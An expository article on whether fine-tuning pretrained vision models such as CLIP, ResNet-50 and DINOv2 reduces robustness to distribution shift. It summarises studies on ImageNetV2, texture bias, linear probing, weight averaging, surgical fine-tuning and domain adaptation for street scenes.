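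## Whether adapted models keep working when the images change

When Vanyan and colleagues removed detail from their satellite test images, their fine-tuned networks' scores fell sharply, although the task stayed the same. Such distribution shifts are common because cameras, hospitals and seasons differ, and people rarely retrain a model for each change.

Adapting a pretrained model might make it less reliable when the images change. The model has trained on very varied images, and fine-tuning it on a narrow set could replace its broad features with ones that work only on that set.

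### A second ImageNet test set

Even ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose accuracy under very small distribution shifts. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same years as ImageNet's and asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to confirm the labels under the original instructions. The new set, now known as ImageNetV2, has 10 images for each of the 1,000 classes.

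"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested models on 10,000 new images collected by following the original ImageNet process. Every model's accuracy was lower on the new images, by about 10 to 14 points. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance explains only about one point of such a drop.

An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. In that case, newer models should have gained little on the new ones. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the scores well:

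new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each one-point gain in accuracy on the old test set came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one, so tuning to the old test set is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

The choice of images mattered much more. For each photograph, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class. They then built three test sets from the same pool, with average agreement of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set than on the original test set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. All three sets had correct labels. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, however, because it was 0.71 for the original images, slightly lower than for the hardest new set.

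Models trained on captioned web images later reduced the drop. CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning (zero-shot classification) by comparing an image's features with those of captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picking the best match. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured 76.6% on ImageNet and 70.5% on ImageNetV2 for a large CLIP model. The line above predicts only 64.8% on ImageNetV2 for that ImageNet score. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the same model reached 86.2% and 76.8%, against a predicted 75.5% on ImageNetV2. Fine-tuning therefore cut CLIP's lead over the line from 5.7 points to 1.3. The 75.5% prediction is rough, since no model in the 2019 study scored above 83% on ImageNet.

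### Texture and shape

Larger shifts, such as from photographs to sketches, remove some of the cues that a network relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on shape or texture. They showed people and CNNs 1,280 images in which the two conflicted, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9% and ResNet-50 22.1%.

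To find out whether the network design or ImageNet caused the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the standard network on images with almost every distortion they tried, apart from blur, but less accurate on normal ImageNet photographs (60.2% against 76.1%). Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the normal ones gave 76.7% on normal photographs, and raised the mean AP for PASCAL VOC detection from 70.7 to 75.1.

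Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the artificial texture in the cue-conflict test covered the background as well as the object, and carried over colours and small pieces of outline. They also objected that people had answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette. Instead, they removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy, which the table gives as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered images.

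| | Texture smoothed | Image cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 61.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9 | 75.8 |

They concluded that older networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning small parts and contours. The two columns are not quite comparable, because by the researchers' own measures the smoothing left about half of the texture while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. In both studies, a ResNet-50 with basic training depends on small details far more than people do. In the newer results, better training removes much of this weakness without a change of design, and CLIP comes close to people.

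The useful cues also differ between fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch and found that those trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on satellite images depended more on texture. Training a network to prefer shape might therefore hurt its performance in those fields.

### Fine-tuning against linear probes on ten shifts

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, tested whether adapting pretrained networks makes them generalise less well. They took networks pretrained with CLIP or MoCo methods and adapted each one either by fine-tuning every weight or by fitting a linear probe. They measured percentage accuracy on familiar images, from the collection used for adaptation, and on shifted images of the same classes. They chose all settings using only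 familiar images.

| Adapted to | Familiar, fine-tuned | Familiar, probe | Shifted images | Shifted, fine-tuned | Shifted, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.3 | 91.8 | CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.3 | 91.8 | STL, another photo collection | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Living-17, animals | 97.1 | 96.5 | Other kinds of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Entity-30, things | 93.6 | 90.6 | Other kinds of the same things | 60.7 | 63.2 |
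| DomainNet sketches | 84.5 | 89.4 | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| FMoW, North America | 56.5 | 49.1 | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 79.7 | ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 79.7 | ImageNet-R, art and sculptures | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 79.7 | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 79.7 | ImageNet-A, photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 27.8 | 45.7 |
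| Average | 85.1 | 82.9 | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

On average, fine-tuning was 2.2 points better than the probe on familiar images and 6.9 points worse on shifted ones. It beat the probe on shifted images only for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the new images closely resemble the old. The average depends a good deal on DomainNet, where the probe did better even on familiar images, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images. Without DomainNet, the gap on shifted images falls to 5.0 points.

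Freezing does not always protect a model when the images change. With the satellite networks, it helped on one blurred dataset and hurt on another. Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could do better than freezing under shift when the pretrained features were weaker, for example with MoCo v1 instead of MoCo v2.

### Why the output layer stops fitting

Kumar and colleagues explained the result with a network simple enough to analyse, which has two layers and no non-linear steps:

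f(x) = vᵀBx

Here x is the image, B turns it into features, and v is the output layer. Pretraining supplies B, and v starts at random or at zero. For a training image x with the correct output y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is:

2 (f(x) − y) v xᵀ

Every change to B is therefore a multiple of xᵀ, so B changes only along directions that occur in the training images. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of them, then xᵀu = 0 and the pretrained features Bu stay unchanged. The output layer changes at the same time and ends up fitting the altered features rather than the unaltered ones.

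For example, suppose an image is just two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by v to get its output. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and v starts at 0. All the training images have x₂ = 0.

- **Linear probe.** Only v can change, and it rises to 1. The network then computes x₁ + x₂, which is right for every image.
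- **Fine-tuning.** Raising either v or b₁ reduces the error, so both rise. With very small steps, their squares grow by equal amounts, and training stops when v × b₁ = 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. No training image involves x₂, so b₂ is still 1. The network now computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. It is perfect on the training images and 21% too low on an image that has only x₂.

Kumar and colleagues proved for the general version of this model that, as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the probe's error on shifted images becomes negligible compared with the error after fine-tuning. This holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. The proof assumes good pretrained features and shifted images that contain directions missing from the training set. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on familiar images because it can correct the features.

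Experiments with real networks agree with most of this. Even when the researchers chose the stopping point using the shifted test images, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the probe. The evidence on how the features move is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, whereas in the linear model the features do not move at all along unfamiliar directions.

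### Probe first, then fine-tune

If the damage comes from an output layer that starts with the wrong weights, starting with better ones should prevent it. Kumar and colleagues first fitted a linear probe, then fine-tuned the whole network with the probe as its initial output layer. In the small example, v would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so the error would be zero and the weights would not change.

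In the real networks, combining the probe with fine-tuning raised average accuracy on shifted images to 68.9%, 9.6 points above ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 above the probe alone. Its accuracy on familiar images was 85.7%, also the highest of the three. On STL it reached 90.7%, against 85.1% for the probe and 82.4% for fine-tuning, so there the adaptation improved on the general features instead of damaging them. The main exception was familiar satellite images, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.5% and the combination 51.8%.

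The method takes about as much computation as fine-tuning, since fitting the probe takes little. On Living-17, it also changed the features about 20 times less than fine-tuning did.

### Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues left fine-tuning as it was and changed the weights afterwards. They averaged every weight of the fine-tuned network with the same weight in the pretrained one:

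θ = (1 − α)θ_pre + αθ_ft

Here θ_pre is the pretrained weights, θ_ft is the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives the original network, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. A network and its fine-tuned copy can usually be averaged because they lie in the same low-loss region, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would give one that performs badly. Neyshabur and colleagues had found something similar for two fine-tuned copies of the same network.

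The table shows a large CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on five shifted versions, including ImageNetV2, sketches and ImageNet-A.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Only the output layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the first and third rows, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

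The averaged network does better on both measures than either of the two networks it combines. It needs no extra training and runs as fast as a single network. However, the pretrained network needs its own working output layer, which CLIP gets from captions, and the experiments cover only classification.

Wortsman and colleagues found that fine-tuning with two different learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracies on shifted images that differed by as much as 8 points. An engineer who picks settings by their accuracy on familiar images can therefore lose a lot of robustness without noticing.

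Newer work still finds that fine-tuning can make models less robust. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning raised a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 68.2% to between 83% and 84%, but lowered its ImageNet-A accuracy from 51.6% to the 40s. Methods that train only a small set of weights best balanced accuracy on the two datasets. In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, Roschkowski (2025) keeps CLIP or DINOv2 frozen and trains several small add-on networks with randomly chosen settings. Averaging their outputs gave better accuracy and robustness than using any one network, which helps when there are too few labels to tune the settings.

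### Which layers to change

The methods so far assume that nobody has labelled any shifted images. Often someone can label a few. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on a large source set and then fine-tuned them on a small labelled set of shifted images, changing one block of layers at a time and freezing the rest. The best block depended on what had changed:

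- With blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, it was the first block. The network has to process pixels differently, but its later layers can stay as they are. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, this beat fine-tuning all layers by almost 3 points.
- With new kinds of the same class, such as different vegetables, it was a middle block.
- When the link between features and labels had changed, it was the last layer. In one artificial test, the researchers renumbered the ten classes in reverse order, so the features were still right and only the answers were wrong.

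They also tested a CLIP model on two natural shifts. Camelyon17 has tissue slides from different hospitals, and the slides differ mostly in lighting and colour. FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. Scores are accuracies in percent.

| Layers fine-tuned on shifted images | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Only the first (embedding) layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
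| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Changing a single layer worked better than changing all of them on the slides, as did changing the last three blocks on the satellite images. The choice of layers matters even more when the shifted images have no labels. In one test, a network adjusted itself to a stream of corrupted ImageNet images by making its own predictions more confident and consistent. Its accuracy was 46.5% without adjustment, 49.0% when only the first block could change, and 1.8% when all layers could change.

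Lee and colleagues note that freezing layers helps because target data is scarce, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images its advantage shrank as they added more data. The gains were also smaller with a different optimiser. Automatic rules for choosing the layers did not beat choosing them by hand, so an engineer would have to try several blocks on held-out shifted images.

### Street scenes without target labels

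Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled images from the target domain. Driving is the usual test case, because computers can easily generate labelled street scenes, whereas labelling every pixel of a real image can take hours. Since about 2023, researchers have asked whether adaptation is still worth the effort when the backbone is already a strong general model.

Martinović, Šarić and colleagues (2026), in *MC-PanDA++*, studied panoptic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel and separates individual objects such as neighbouring cars. They trained on 9,400 computer-generated scenes from the Synthia collection and tested on two sets of real photographs, Cityscapes (European streets in fair weather) and Vistas (streets worldwide in all conditions). They measured panoptic quality, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how well the network finds the right regions and how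 accurately it outlines them.

Plain self-training, as in the experiments of Zoph and colleagues, trains a student network on a teacher's predictions for unlabelled images. Here the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so mistakes can reinforce themselves. The full method reduces this by giving less weight to outlines the teacher predicts with low confidence and by excluding individual low-confidence points from training.

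| Training | Cityscapes, Swin-B | Cityscapes, DINOv2 | Vistas, Swin-B | Vistas, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes only | 30.8 | 36.0 | 25.2 | 33.7 |
| Plain self-training | 39.6 | 39.7 | 32.2 | 33.6 |
| Full adaptation method | 47.4 | 48.5 | 38.7 | 44.2 |

Switching from Swin-B, a transformer with supervised ImageNet weights, to DINOv2 added 5.2 points on Cityscapes and 8.5 on Vistas before any adaptation. Plain self-training then added 3.7 points on Cityscapes and nothing on Vistas, whereas the full adaptation method added 12.5 and 10.5 points to the same DINOv2 network. Plain self-training therefore gained little because it is a crude form of adaptation, not because a strong backbone makes adaptation almost unnecessary.

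The two kinds of gain overlap, though. On Cityscapes, DINOv2's lead over Swin-B shrank from 5.2 points to 1.1 once both networks had the full adaptation, but on Vistas, the more varied set, the lead was still 5.5 points.

Careless adaptation can also make a model worse. Martinović and colleagues trained a DINOv2 network on real street scenes in clear weather, then adapted it to fog, night, rain and snow. Plain self-training lowered its score from 48.7 to 43.3, while their full method raised it to 55.5.

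In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) studied how the gain from adaptation depends on the initial set of labelled images. They adapted the large DINOv2 network to unlabelled Cityscapes images for the simpler task of labelling pixels by class. They also tested every network on WildDash2, a varied set of difficult driving scenes not used in training, to check whether adapting to Cityscapes caused the network to lose more general knowledge. Scores are mean intersection over union.

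| Labelled training images | Cityscapes, not adapted | Cityscapes, adapted | WildDash2, not adapted | WildDash2, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generated set | 71.8 | 79.8 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| Three generated sets | 79.7 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| One real set | 77.7 | 80.3 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| Three real sets | 83.0 | 82.7 | 73.9 | 74.7 |

Adaptation added 8.0 points with one generated dataset and nothing with three real ones. We would expect this from the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, since there is less to gain when the source images are already close to the target. There was also little room for improvement, because training on real Cityscapes labels gives about 85.

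Adaptation never lowered the score on WildDash2. One likely reason is that the method penalises the network when its features drift away from the pretrained ones, which preserves much of the general knowledge. Adaptation also reduced the effect of a poor choice of source images. Swapping one of the three generated sets for another lowered the unadapted network's score by 3.8 points and the adapted network's by only 0.7.

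With three real source sets and 186 labelled Cityscapes images, the adapted network scored 84.7, matching one trained on all the Cityscapes labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 186 images reached 83.5. Englert and colleagues doubt that a point or two justifies the extra complexity for most driving systems. Adaptation helped more in the panoptic study, with gains of 6.6 to 8.5 points even when the source was more realistic generated scenes. But that study used a smaller backbone, a harder task and a single source set, all of which leave more room for adaptation to improve the results.

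### When adaptation and generality compete

Adapting a pretrained model makes it generalise less well when the training images are narrow, the later images differ from them a lot, and the pretrained features already work well on those later images. CLIP on ImageNet-A is the clearest case. Fine-tuning can do less harm when the pretrained model is poor at the task, as CLIP was on shifted satellite and wildlife images, where it scored below 30% without fine-tuning. Even there, averaging the pretrained weights back in raised the fine-tuned network's score by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 on the wildlife ones, so the two sets of weights were complementary.

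The gains from adapting a network tend to add to the generality it got from pretraining when the adaptation uses images that contain the kind of change the model will face, or when the method keeps the network close to its pretrained state. In pathology, for example, hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a model's features can reflect the hospital more than the disease. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) compares ten networks before and after fine-tuning, and finds that 8 of the 10 most robust of these 20 versions were fine-tuned. Every network also rose in a combined ranking on three other benchmarks. In one network, before fine-tuning, groups of similar features matched the hospital with a score of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match, and matched the presence of cancer no better than chance. After fine-tuning, they matched the presence of cancer with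 a score of 0.67.

These gains may not extend to shifts that nobody anticipated. *LAION-C* (2025) tests large web-trained models on six unusual distortions, such as mosaics and stickers, because the models already handle the older standard set well. Accuracy fell much more sharply on the new distortions. Fine-tuning a very large network on them restored most of the lost accuracy, but probably by teaching it cues specific to those distortions. A team that expects its images to change should therefore hold out some images from a different camera, hospital or season, and use them to choose the learning rate and the layers to fine-tune.
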